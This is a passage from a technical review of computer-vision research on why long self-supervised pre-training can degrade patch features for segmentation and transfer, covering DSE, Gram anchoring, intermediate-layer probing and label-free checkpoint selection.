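The study's largest model, with 2 billion weights, made a single pass over about 14 billion squares. Average downstream scores rose from 0.572 to 0.608 as model size increased from 0.5 billion to 2 billion weights. The fMoW networks, by contrast, saw the same images 1,000 times. Their decline in transfer may come from this repetition, as in Zhai's experiments with a small source dataset, but it is not the usual kind of overfitting because accuracy on fMoW itself never fell. Pre-training on a much larger satellite collection for the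 same number of steps would show whether transfer still peaks early.

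## Longer self-supervised training and image segmentation

The satellite networks classified whole images on both source and target data, but moving to segmentation changes the task as well. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2025 paper by Dai, Xu and colleagues, measured how well sixteen self-supervised methods did on segmentation during pre-training. For several of them, segmentation got much worse late in training while image classification was still improving.

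### Sixteen methods on four benchmarks

Dai and colleagues pre-trained each method on ImageNet, in most cases for 800 epochs. Every ten epochs, they tested it by training a linear classifier on the frozen features of each image patch. The four benchmarks were PASCAL VOC (everyday objects), COCO-Stuff (objects and their surroundings), ADE20K (indoor and outdoor scenes) and Cityscapes (streets).

The table shows nine of the methods on two benchmarks. MoCo v3 contrasts images with each other, as SimCLR does. BYOL predicts a second network's features for another view of the same image, and I-JEPA predicts the features of hidden regions. iBOT is DINO with an extra loss on hidden patches. SwAV sorts images into clusters and predicts an image's cluster from another view of it.

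| Method | Network | PASCAL VOC, best (mIoU) | PASCAL VOC, last | Gap | ADE20K, best (mIoU) | ADE20K, last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Transformer, small | 51.1 | 5.9 | 45.2 | 18.3 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| DINO | Transformer, small | 57.1 | 45.8 | 11.3 | 23.4 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| I-JEPA | Transformer, medium | 60.2 | 52.6 | 7.6 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 6.7 | 18.8 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
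| iBOT | Transformer, small | 67.4 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 3.7 |
| Masked autoencoder | Transformer, small | 49.2 | 47.9 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 0.7 |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 0.4 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 0.6 |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

The gaps can change which method looks better. On PASCAL VOC, Barlow Twins beats DINO by 5.6 points if both use their last checkpoint, but DINO wins by 5.3 points if both use their best.

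MoCo v3's last checkpoint is nearly useless for segmentation. It labels 75.5% of PASCAL VOC's pixels correctly, about what a classifier would get by labeling nearly every pixel as background. Its ImageNet accuracy had kept rising, so the usual monitoring would not have revealed the problem.

An earlier checkpoint beat the last one in 67 of the 68 combinations of model and benchmark. That count means little, because picking the best of several noisy scores would alone nearly always put some earlier checkpoint ahead, and the paper has no error bars. This selection effect could explain many of the gaps under one point, but not the gaps for MoCo v3, DINO, I-JEPA or BYOL.

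Seven of the nine methods that used a ResNet-50 had gaps of 1.5 points or less on every benchmark. But the use of transformers doesn't fully explain the larger gaps, since BYOL declined badly with a ResNet-50 and the masked autoencoder declined little with a transformer. SwAV's small gap is partly due to its shorter training. Dai and colleagues trained it for only 400 epochs because it collapsed in longer runs.

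Fine-tuning reduced the gaps, as it did with Deng's supervised networks. Dai and colleagues repeated the test with fine-tuning for ten methods on three benchmarks. The average gap, excluding MoCo v3, fell from 3.0 points to 1.1. DINO's gap on PASCAL VOC fell from 11.3 points to 1.4, but MoCo v3 had a gap of 39.2 points there even after fine-tuning.

The decline also appeared in other dense tasks, though unevenly. Dai and colleagues tested five of the transformers on DAVIS, a benchmark in which models track objects through a video by matching patches between frames. The masked autoencoder lost 8.0 points between its best and last checkpoints, and I-JEPA lost 5.1. DINO, which had lost 11.3 points on PASCAL VOC, lost only 0.1. When DINO was used to estimate the distance to each point in a room, its typical error rose from 0.515 at its best checkpoint to 0.553 at its last.

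### The same images with a different task

The decline on COCO-Stuff could have two causes. COCO's photographs differ from ImageNet's, and segmentation differs from the image-level task that most of these methods train on. To separate them, Dai and colleagues pre-trained DINO on COCO itself and changed nothing else. Segmentation on COCO peaked at 36.3 mIoU and ended at 32.3, a gap of 4.0 points, compared with 4.4 when DINO was pre-trained on ImageNet.

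The change of task therefore explains most of DINO's decline, and the different photographs explain little of it. A team that chose DINO's checkpoint by classification accuracy on held-out source images would lose several points on segmentation even if the target images came from the same collection. Ben-David's bound doesn't rule out this loss because it compares the error on two sets of images for one task. The distance between the distributions could be zero and the checkpoint could still be the wrong one for segmentation.

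The remedy also differs, because pre-training on images closer to the target would help if the images were the problem, but if the task is the problem, a team could keep its source images and change what it measures on them. For example, it could segment a few hundred labelled ones at each checkpoint. In the COCO experiment, that amounts to ordinary validation and should pick a checkpoint close to the best.

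Dai and colleagues also conclude that the decline is not overfitting. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this, since a network that had overfitted to COCO's training images would also do worse on COCO's test images. The experiment also covers only one method, and the change of task may matter less for a masked autoencoder, whose training loss already applies to individual patches and whose gaps were small.

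### A label-free score for patch features

Few teams have segmentation labels for their source images, so Dai and colleagues devised a score that needs none, the Dense representation Structure Estimator (DSE). Like the Fisher trace in the satellite study, it uses only pre-training images. It looks directly at the patch features:

$$\text{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda\, M_{\text{dim}} .$$

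The difference $M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}}$ measures how well the features separate classes. A classifier that assigns each patch to the class with the nearest centre is right when patches lie close to their own class centre and far from the others. The method has no labels, so it clusters the patches with k-means and treats each cluster as a class.

This has a catch. K-means puts every patch in the cluster with the nearest centre, so asking whether each patch is nearest to its own centre always gives the answer yes. Dai and colleagues avoid this by comparing distances with the size of the whole cluster. With $k$ clusters, $N_j$ patches in cluster $j$ and cluster centres $\mu_i$,

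$$M_{\text{inter}} = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{z\in j}\min_{i\neq j}\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert, \qquad M_{\text{intra}} = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i(Z_j)}{\sqrt{N_j-1}} .$$

$M_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster. $M_{\text{intra}}$ estimates the radius of a cluster from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Z_j$, the matrix of the cluster's features with their average subtracted.

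That estimate of the radius is too large. The typical distance of a patch from its cluster's centre depends on the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, but the formula uses their plain sum. For singular values of 3 and 4, it gives 7 instead of 5, and the excess grows with the number of directions in which the cluster spreads. This may be why the separation term is often negative, at −1.22 for one DINO checkpoint, as if the clusters were wider than the distances between them. The score can still be used to rank checkpoints if the excess stays about the same during training.

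$M_{\text{dim}}$ is the effective rank, which measures how many directions the features really use. It starts from the singular values of a matrix of patch features taken from many different images and converts them to shares that add up to 1:

$$M_{\text{dim}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give 1.38 because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. When the effective rank collapses, patches that show different things get nearly the same features, so a linear classifier has trouble telling them apart. To justify this term, Dai and colleagues prove that the error falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows, but only under the strong assumption that the class centres also move further apart, in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions.

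The weight $\lambda$ puts the two parts on the same scale. It is the standard deviation of the separation term across all checkpoints, divided by that of the effective rank. A checkpoint's score therefore depends on which other checkpoints are in the pool. The final scores are available only after the run ends, so DSE can be used to choose a checkpoint but not to decide when to stop training.

The two parts of the score track different failures. In MoCo v3, the effective rank of the patch features collapsed. In DINO, segmentation performance dropped at around epoch 300, as the distances between clusters shrank faster than the clusters themselves. Averaged over methods and benchmarks, Kendall's $\tau$ between score and mIoU was 0.39 for separation alone, 0.24 for effective rank alone and 0.57 for the two together. Existing label-free scores, computed on whole-image features, had an average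 $\tau$ between −0.30 and −0.02.

### From three candidates to one result

The selection procedure has three steps:

1. Compute DSE for every saved checkpoint, using 2,048 ImageNet images.
2. Keep the checkpoints whose score is the highest among themselves and their two neighbours on either side.
3. Of these, keep the three with the highest scores.

The checkpoint DSE selected scored on average 3.0 mIoU points higher than the last one, across sixteen methods and four benchmarks. Choosing with labels on each benchmark would have gained 3.6 points, so DSE achieved about 80% of that gain, in about a hundredth of the computing time. Choosing by training loss lost 1.0 point relative to the last checkpoint.

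That average gain comes largely from MoCo v3. Without it, the average is 2.0 points, and half of the 64 individual gains are 0.7 points or less. In practice, the method is useful for catching the few runs that go badly wrong.

Dai and colleagues do not explain how they get from three candidates to the single result they give for each benchmark. They could have taken the candidate with the highest DSE, which needs no labels, or the one that did best on the benchmark, which does. Some of the results are easier to explain if they used labels. DSE depends only on ImageNet images, so its top candidate must be the same checkpoint for all four benchmarks. For the method Mugs, the selected checkpoint matches the last one exactly on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, both in mIoU and in the share of correct pixels, but on COCO-Stuff it is better by 0.9 points in mIoU and 1.0 point in the share of correct pixels.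 One checkpoint could produce this pattern by coincidence, but the pattern would be less surprising if they chose a checkpoint separately for each benchmark.

DINO's results raise the same doubt. On PASCAL VOC, Kendall's $\tau$ between DSE and mIoU was 0.07, so the score ranked DINO's checkpoints almost at random. The selected checkpoint still recovered 10.5 of the 11.3 points. A score can peak at good checkpoints even if it ranks checkpoints poorly overall, but using labels to pick the best of three candidates would also improve the result.

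If the choice among the three checkpoints relied on labels, 3.0 points is an upper estimate of the gain for a team without labels. The method would still help a team with a small labelled set, because comparing three checkpoints takes far fewer labels than comparing eighty.

Dai and colleagues also added DSE to the training objective and continued training for ten epochs from a good checkpoint. Segmentation scores on PASCAL VOC rose from 56.6 to 57.8 for DINO and from 49.1 to 52.1 for MoCo v3. When they added only the separation term to MoCo v3, its features collapsed.

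### Patch features that drift towards the summary

*DINOv3* (2025) reports the same decline in a much larger model, a transformer with 6.7 billion weights. Meta trained it for a million iterations of 4,096 images each. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance on PASCAL VOC fell after about 200,000 iterations and ended below its early level.

Repeated images are an unlikely cause of the decline. Two hundred thousand iterations use about 820 million images, and the largest part of the training data contains 1.7 billion, so the network had not yet seen most of those even once. The exception is ImageNet, which filled a tenth of the iterations. The network had seen each ImageNet image about 64 times by then. Repetition could still explain the decline in the satellite networks.

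A vision transformer produces a list of numbers, or features, for each patch of an image and another list, the class token, that summarises the whole image. Classification uses the class token, and segmentation uses the patch features. The team traced the problem to the patch features becoming more similar to the class token as training went on. Segmentation was best when that similarity was low.

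This hurts because patches that become more similar to the class token also become more similar to each other. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common. Suppose a patch of sky and a patch of boat each have a similarity of $c$ to the class token, and share nothing else. Their similarity to each other is then $c^2$. If $c$ rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the similarity between sky and boat rises from 0.09 to 0.64, which makes them harder for a linear classifier to tell apart.

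Maps of the similarity between one patch and all the others fit this account. At 200,000 iterations, a patch was similar mainly to those around it, but by 600,000 it was also similar to many unrelated patches. The training loss has one part for the whole image and another for hidden patches, and the team concluded that the whole-image part gradually came to dominate.

The run also separates the effect of changing the images from the effect of changing the task. ObjectNet tests object classification, as ImageNet does, but with unusual photographs. ObjectNet scores kept improving with longer training, including after the team repaired the patch features. The best training length differed far more between classification and segmentation than between ImageNet and ObjectNet.

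The studies disagree about which network sizes are affected. According to *DINOv3*, the decline appears in long runs of models with more than about 300 million weights. Dai and colleagues found it in transformers with about 20 million, and for iBOT the smaller of two networks declined more. Their ImageNet runs had as many iterations as Meta's but used a thousandth of the images, so the size at which the decline starts may depend on the data and the training recipe.

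### Gram anchoring

The team used an early checkpoint as a teacher and kept training. They call this method Gram anchoring, after the Gram matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. The simplest alternative, keeping the checkpoint from iteration 200,000, would have lost the later gains in classification.

Let $X_S$ hold the patch features of the network in training, one row per patch, with each row scaled to length 1. Let $X_G$ hold the features that the earlier checkpoint, the Gram teacher, gives to the same image. The extra loss is

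$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. In an image with only the sky and boat patches, a teacher similarity of 0.10 and a current similarity of 0.64 give a loss of $2\times 0.54^2 = 0.58$, because each pair appears in the table twice.

The loss restricts the similarities between patches but not the features themselves. Rotating all the features together changes $X_S$ but not $X_S X_S^\top$. The network can therefore keep learning as long as patches that had dissimilar features in the early checkpoint remain dissimilar. Copying the teacher's features directly, as the satellite team did for the early layers, is a tighter restriction.

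The team turned on the loss only after a million iterations, when the patch features were badly degraded. Segmentation and other dense tasks improved within 10,000 iterations. After that, the team replaced the teacher every 10,000 iterations with a running average of the current network, so it needed the early checkpoint only to start the repair. In a refined version, the team gave the teacher each image at twice the resolution and shrank the resulting feature map to match, which smoothed out stray patches.

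| Gram teacher | Teacher's resolution | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Iteration 200,000 | Normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Iteration 200,000 | Double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Iteration 100,000 | Double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Gram anchoring gained up to 5.4 points on ADE20K and lost 0.2 or 0.3 points on ImageNet. Resolution accounts for 2.1 of the 5.4 points, so early similarities do not explain the whole gain.

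Someone still has to choose a checkpoint, but a much wider range of checkpoints works for a teacher than for a final model. Teachers from iterations 100,000 and 200,000 worked equally well on segmentation, while one from iteration 1,000,000 made the results worse because its own patch features had already degraded. Dai and colleagues suggest using DSE to pick the teacher, instead of picking the iteration by hand as Meta did, but they have not tested this.

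The table has no row for the early checkpoint evaluated on its own, so it does not show how much segmentation accuracy would be lost by stopping training there. In a separate comparison of training data, a model trained for 200,000 iterations reached 87.2% on ImageNet. If that model was the same size as the main one, stopping early would have lowered classification accuracy by about one point.

Meta also trained smaller models to imitate the finished one, using the same losses for a million iterations. These models did not show the decline, so they needed no Gram anchoring in that phase. Their teacher was fixed, whereas the large model had learned from a running average of itself, so drift between a network and its own average could be part of the cause. However, most of the smaller models had 300 million weights or fewer, and Meta reports that models of that size were not at risk of the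 decline.

### Anchors with different strengths

Gram anchoring preserves the similarities of one teacher, so its effect depends on what that teacher does well. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* with transformers of four sizes. They trained each size on ImageNet for 300 epochs, once with only DINO's whole-image loss and once with iBOT's loss on hidden patches as well.

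| Network size | PASCAL VOC, DINO (mIoU) | PASCAL VOC, with patch loss | DAVIS tracking, DINO | DAVIS tracking, with patch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 53.1 | 56.0 | 60.1 | 59.3 |
| Base | 65.6 | 67.9 | 61.8 | 55.5 |
| Large | 71.9 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Huge | 72.9 | 82.0 | 62.2 | 62.6 |

The patch loss improved segmentation at every network size, but it lowered tracking scores in the two smaller networks, by 6.3 points in the base one. Segmentation works better when all parts of a building have similar features, while tracking needs features that tell one window or dog from another, so the two tasks can favour different checkpoints. In the small network, the patch loss raised tracking scores at earlier checkpoints but was lowering them by epoch 300.

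Weng and colleagues used two label-free tests to find what information the networks had lost. One fits a linear model to recover a patch's colours and textures from its features. The other crops an image and checks whether the patches in the crop match the right part of the original. In the base network, the patch loss reduced correct matches by 16.9 percentage points but left colour and texture largely intact. In the large and huge networks, matching improved by three to four points, but colour and texture became harder to recover from the last layers.

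They then added Gram anchoring from epoch 260, with a teacher from epoch 250. With a teacher from the same run, the base network's tracking score rose from 55.5 to 57.6. With a teacher from the run without the patch loss, it rose to 61.4, close to the 61.8 of the network that had never used that loss. In the large network, the same-run teacher improved segmentation but worsened tracking, while the other teacher improved tracking but somewhat reduced segmentation accuracy.

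An anchor can preserve only the useful similarities its teacher already has. The weak result with the same-run teacher may also reflect when that teacher was taken. It came from epoch 250, five sixths of the way through the run, whereas Meta's best teachers came from the first fifth, and a late teacher had already failed in Meta's experiments. Weng and colleagues did not try an earlier one. They also compare single scores without error bars, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

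### Gram anchoring on tissue slides

*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) applied Gram anchoring to microscope images of tumour tissue, where the usual distribution shift is a change of hospital, scanner or stain. The network has about 1.1 billion weights and trained on 500 million image tiles. Training ran for 450,000 steps with DINO's and iBOT's losses, then for another 20,000 with a Gram loss. The teacher for the Gram loss was the checkpoint from step 200,000, which the team chose because it came before the patch features began to degrade.

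| Measure | Before Gram anchoring | After Gram anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to a change of hospital (PathoROB) | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Average over ten tile and slide tasks (EVA) | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Predicting gene activity from tissue (HEST) | 0.414 | 0.404 |

The robustness index is the share of a tile's nearest neighbours that show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital. It rose most on Camelyon, the tumour-slide dataset on which Miller and colleagues found that the link between source and target accuracy broke down. So a loss designed to protect patch features may also help slightly when the images change. Among the ten EVA tasks, scores rose most for outlining cell nuclei and grading tumours, as expected if the patch features had improved.

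The improvement is small, and the comparison does not isolate its cause. The anchored network trained for 20,000 more steps, and the HERO team did not train a copy for those extra steps without the Gram loss. Most of the model's robustness was there before anchoring, when it already scored 0.881, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, the strongest competing model. Gene prediction got worse by about as much as robustness improved, so the checkpoint from before anchoring would be better for gene prediction.

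## Earlier layers compared with earlier checkpoints

Gram anchoring repairs the last layer of a long-trained network using similarities taken from an earlier checkpoint. But a lower layer of the final network may still hold the features needed for the target data. If so, a team could use that layer and would not need an earlier checkpoint.

### A classifier at every layer

*Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision transformer with 12 successive blocks and 86 million weights, pre-trained with labels on ImageNet-21K. The team froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the features from each block for each of 11 target datasets. Five of these were versions of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruption, and the team both trained and tested those classifiers on corrupted images.

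They had no direct measure of how far each target lies from ImageNet-21K, so they ranked the targets by accuracy after fine-tuning and treated lower accuracy as a sign of a larger shift. The last blocks gave the best features on flowers, the highest-ranked target, but fell further behind the middle blocks as the targets' rank dropped.

A larger study by mostly the same team, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, gives exact scores for the same kind of network. The last column shows how far the last block's score falls below the best score at any position in the network.

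| Target | After fine-tuning (%) | Frozen, last block (%) | Frozen, best position (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.15 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.02 | 91.4 | 92.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 97.23 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 89.58 | 60.1 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

The researchers used test scores to pick the best of 96 positions, eight in each of 12 blocks, so the winner's curse inflates the shortfall. Each corrupted set has 2,000 test images. If the errors of the 96 scores correlate at 0.8, the inflation could be about one point, which is half the shortfall on altered contrast but cannot explain a shortfall of 10.5 points.

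The ranking is less certain than the shortfalls. Heavy noise makes a small picture harder for any network to recognise, so low fine-tuned accuracy may reflect a hard task rather than a distant one. A poor last block also leaves more room for improvement. Measured as a share of the last block's mistakes, only the gain on speckle noise stands out. The best position removes about 26% of the mistakes there, compared with 18% on flowers, 11% on altered contrast and 9% on CIFAR-10.

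In a better-controlled test, the larger study trained the classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and scored them on images corrupted at three strengths. As the corruption got stronger, the best position moved to lower blocks and the gain from using it grew. The classes and the classifiers' training data stayed the same, so this move is good evidence that shift favours lower layers.

That study covered 15 models and 18 datasets. Using the best position instead of the last block cut errors by 15.7% for the supervised transformers, but by only 7.6% for the DINOv3 models, which processed about 16 times as many image patches in pre-training. The last block's shortfall was therefore smaller in the models with more pre-training. The families also differ in training method and image variety, so this comparison doesn't show how the last layer changes during a single training run.

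### The best place inside a block

Probing normally uses the output of a whole block, but each block has several steps. Attention first combines information across patches. A feedforward network then handles each patch separately. It expands the patch's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies an activation function that pushes most negative values close to zero, and compresses the result back to 768. A normalisation step rescales the numbers before attention and again before the feedforward network.

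The table gives the best score over all 12 blocks at three of the places that Odonnat and colleagues tested.

| Target | Block output (%) | Normalisation before the feedforward network (%) | Activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.62 | 96.62 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07 | 92.20 | 85.30 |
| Sketches | 32.99 | 33.07 | 34.90 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.75 | 67.75 | 71.15 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.80 | 59.95 | 63.35 |

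The activation performed best on all five corrupted sets, sketches and clip art, beating the block output by 1 to 3.7 points. It was 5 to 7 points worse on flowers, pets and clean CIFAR-10. The normalised input to the feedforward network always performed close to the block output, so the team recommends it when the size of the shift is unknown.

They suggest that spreading the features over more dimensions makes classes easier to separate, the activation filters out noise, and compression then loses some of the benefit. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the feedforward network's first step also produces 3,072 numbers, yet it gave worse features than the activation did in the last block of four larger models.

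In the larger study, the activation was the best place to take features from in 64.8% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. Always using the last block's activation helped in 63.7% of them, but on the 86-million-weight transformer it averaged 55.2%, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary block output. Changing only the depth, while still using block outputs, recovered only 32% of the available gain on average, compared with 78% for the activation at its best depth.

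How an image is summarised also matters. The first study used the class token, while the larger one averaged the patch features and rescaled them. The best score on speckle noise was 63.35% in the first study and 70.6% in the second, a bigger difference than between features taken from different places in a block.

### The last layer after fine-tuning

When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the network on each target and probed it again, accuracy rose steadily towards the last block. They attribute the change to the upper blocks specialising in different classes. In pre-training, these blocks learn to separate the source classes, which may help little on the target. Fine-tuning trains the whole network through a classifier attached to the last block, so the upper blocks specialise in the target classes instead. Deng and colleagues found a similar reversal between early and late checkpoints.

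Fine-tuning also helps much more than moving to another layer. On speckle noise, switching from the frozen last block to the best frozen layer gives about a third of the gain from fine-tuning. The share is 13% on altered contrast and about 10% on clean CIFAR-10. The remaining gap does not prove that pre-training destroyed useful features, because fine-tuning also teaches the network new ones.

### Classifiers on intermediate layers

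The ImageNet-21K transformer had to learn new classes. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (OOD means out-of-distribution), Uselis and Oh (2025) kept the source classes and changed the images or the mix of groups. They froze fully trained, publicly available networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They compared the layer that normally feeds the final classifier (the "last layer") with the best layer below it.

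In one version of the experiment, the classifiers trained only on source images. The table shows the accuracy of convolutional networks on the worst-performing group of target images.

| Dataset | Last layer (%) | Best lower layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA (faces, with several misleading clues) | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The gains were smaller on other shifts. Average accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by 0.9 on ImageNet-A and by 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

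Uselis and Oh call this setting "zero-shot", but they chose the layer and the training settings on a labelled target validation set, which for the CIFAR datasets was half of the target test images. Someone without those labels would have to guess the layer, and the best layer varied between datasets.

In the other version, the classifiers trained on labelled target images. With the whole validation set, the best lower layer of a convolutional network beat the last layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits, where the link between colour and digit changes, and by 6.3 on MultiCelebA. For vision transformers, the differences on three datasets were only +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points. In these comparisons the best layer was picked in hindsight, because no validation images remained for choosing it. Lower layers helped most when target labels were scarce. With at most 3% of the validation set, they led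 by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

A poor score from the last layer does not always mean that the layer has lost information. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained on the last layer with source images reached 79.4%, while one trained with labelled target images reached 93.9%, close to the 94.0% from the layer below. The last layer still held nearly everything needed for the target, but training on source images had led the classifier to use it badly. Using the target labels to retrain the classifier on the last layer also worked better than using them to choose a lower layer, which gave 87.1%. On the coloured digits, however, retraining could not make up for the information missing from the last layer.

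To explain the difference between layers, Uselis and Oh measured how far new images of a group land from the training images of the same group:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\,1 - \frac{d(\text{training},\,\text{new})}{d(\text{training},\,\text{training})}\right| ,$$

where $d$ is the average squared distance between features. If the training images of blond men are 10 apart on average and new ones are 14 from them, the sensitivity is 0.4. For such minority groups it was highest at the last layer. Uselis and Oh suspect that the network had memorised its few minority examples. An earlier checkpoint might have memorised less, but they tested only finished networks.

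### Training on several layers at once

Lower layers can also help during pre-training. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bootleg, a method based on I-JEPA. Both train a network to predict the features that a teacher computes for hidden image regions. As in DINO, the teacher's weights are a running average of the network's own. Bootleg predicts features from blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12 of a 12-block teacher, while I-JEPA predicts only those from the last block.

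The team trained small transformers on ImageNet for 50 to 1,200 epochs and tested their frozen features on ImageNet classification. With the last block as the only target, accuracy peaked around 100 epochs and was more than 9 points lower by 1,200. With all four blocks as targets, accuracy improved until 600 epochs, reaching 75.3%, then levelled off. Tests every ten epochs during the 1,200-epoch runs showed the same pattern. After epoch 200, the network with one target got worse, and its features began to vary in far fewer directions.

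Lowe and colleagues attribute this to circular training. The network learns to predict features from an averaged copy of itself, the teacher, so the features can drift away from the image. The first block's output stays close to the pixels, which keeps the targets tied to the image. Even with four targets, removing the teacher lowered accuracy by at least 50 points.

Unlike the decline under distribution shift, this one occurred on the source data itself, so ordinary validation on labeled source data would have found the early peak. The size of the decline is uncertain. The paper gives two scores, 68.6% and 73.9%, for what seems to be the same 300-epoch network with one target, compared with 74.4% for Bootleg. Lowe and colleagues note that I-JEPA is more sensitive than Bootleg to the random seed and training settings, so other runs might decline much less.

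### Moving down a layer or back in time

Using an earlier layer requires only the final weights, which are often all that a developer releases. One pass through the network gives the features of every layer, whereas each checkpoint needs its own pass. Sixty checkpoints of an 86-million-weight network take about 21 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, but sixty of DINOv3's largest model would take about 1.6 terabytes. An earlier checkpoint is easier to evaluate directly because it comes with a working classifier, while an earlier layer needs a new one.

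A lower layer can help only if it still holds the useful features, which it may not after long training. In the satellite study, restoring the last checkpoint's early layers to earlier weights improved its transfer, which suggests that long training had changed the lower layers too. The right depth also depends on the training recipe, because stronger weight decay on the classification head seems to move information about the source classes into the upper layers. Neither an earlier layer nor an earlier checkpoint helps much when a team can fine-tune on plenty of target labels, since fine-tuning usually favours the last layer and a late checkpoint.

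Neither Odonnat's team, nor Uselis and Oh, nor Lowe and colleagues compared earlier layers with earlier checkpoints from the same run. A simple experiment would be to save checkpoints during one run, train a classifier on every layer of each, and compare the best lower layer of the final checkpoint with the best earlier checkpoint. Testing ten checkpoints of a 12-block transformer at eight places per block on 18 targets would take 17,280 classifiers, about a fifth of the number that Odonnat's team trained on image models.

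Deng's network for handwritten digits would be a good place to start this comparison, because its frozen features were 8 points worse at epoch 200 than at epoch 5. If a lower layer of the epoch-200 network made up those 8 points, the final network would still contain the information needed for the digits, and the earlier checkpoint would be unnecessary. If no layer did, only the earlier checkpoint would help.

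## Choosing a checkpoint with few or no target labels

A team that wants to use an earlier checkpoint or an earlier layer has to choose which one, usually with little labelled target data. Of the scores described so far, LogME and LEEP need labelled target images, Neural Coherence needs a handful of unlabelled ones, and the Fisher trace and DSE need only pre-training data. With enough target labels and computing time, a team can adapt every candidate to the target and keep the one that does best on held-out target images, instead of using these scores.

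### Adapting one model or all of them

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, compared that method with one that takes less compute, adapting only the model with the best source validation score. They pre-trained vision transformers on ImageNet and ImageNet-21K, using 28 combinations of weight decay, regularisation and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They then fine-tuned the models on target tasks that included classifying CIFAR-100, pet and satellite images and predicting distances to vehicles.

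Across five target datasets, choosing a model by source validation usually worked as well as choosing it with labelled target data. There were a few clear exceptions, but the paper plots the differences without listing them. It does list exact accuracies on ImageNet for nine network designs pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Choosing each design's model by its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which stands in for labelled target data, beat choosing it by source validation by an average of only 0.19 points. The difference ranged from a loss of 0.58 points to a gain of 1.49, with the largest gain for a transformer with 307 million weights.

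This saves a lot of compute. For CIFAR-100, the team tried three learning rates and two training lengths, a total of 37,500 training steps for each pre-trained model. Adapting all 28 versions of one network design takes about 1.05 million steps, or 540 million images, compared with about 390 million images for a full 300-epoch pre-training run on ImageNet.

Steiner and colleagues also found that labelled target images can mislead if the network has already seen them. They had set aside 1% of ImageNet's training images for validation, but their pre-training set, ImageNet-21K, contains those images. Large networks memorised them during long pre-training, so their validation scores no longer tracked their test scores. The team therefore switched to ImageNet-V2.

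All of these candidates were separately trained models. The study supports source validation for choosing among training recipes, not for choosing an epoch.

### Source data from several domains

Some source data come from several distinct sets, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same objects, or slides from several hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three ways to choose a model in this setting:

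- Source validation pools held-out images from all the source domains and again assumes that the target resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains one model per source domain with that domain missing, tests each model on its missing domain and averages the scores. It then retrains on all the domains with the best settings. It assumes that the target is one more draw from the same family of domains.
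- Oracle selection uses labelled target images. It needs no assumption about how source and target relate, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

With three source domains, leave-one-domain-out validation estimates performance on a new domain from only three held-out domains, although it seems to be the best simulation of a shift. It also selects training settings, not a checkpoint, because the final model comes from a new run on all the source domains, in which the best epoch may be different.

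Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a version of it carefully. For each target, a ResNet-18 had 64 candidate settings. The rule kept the 16 with the best source validation scores and then chose the one with the highest

$$R = \text{mean} - \text{standard deviation}$$

of its accuracies on the left-out domains. Settings that score 60%, 70% and 80% get $70 - 8.2 = 61.8$, while settings that score 66%, 68% and 70% get $68 - 1.6 = 66.4$ and win despite a lower mean.

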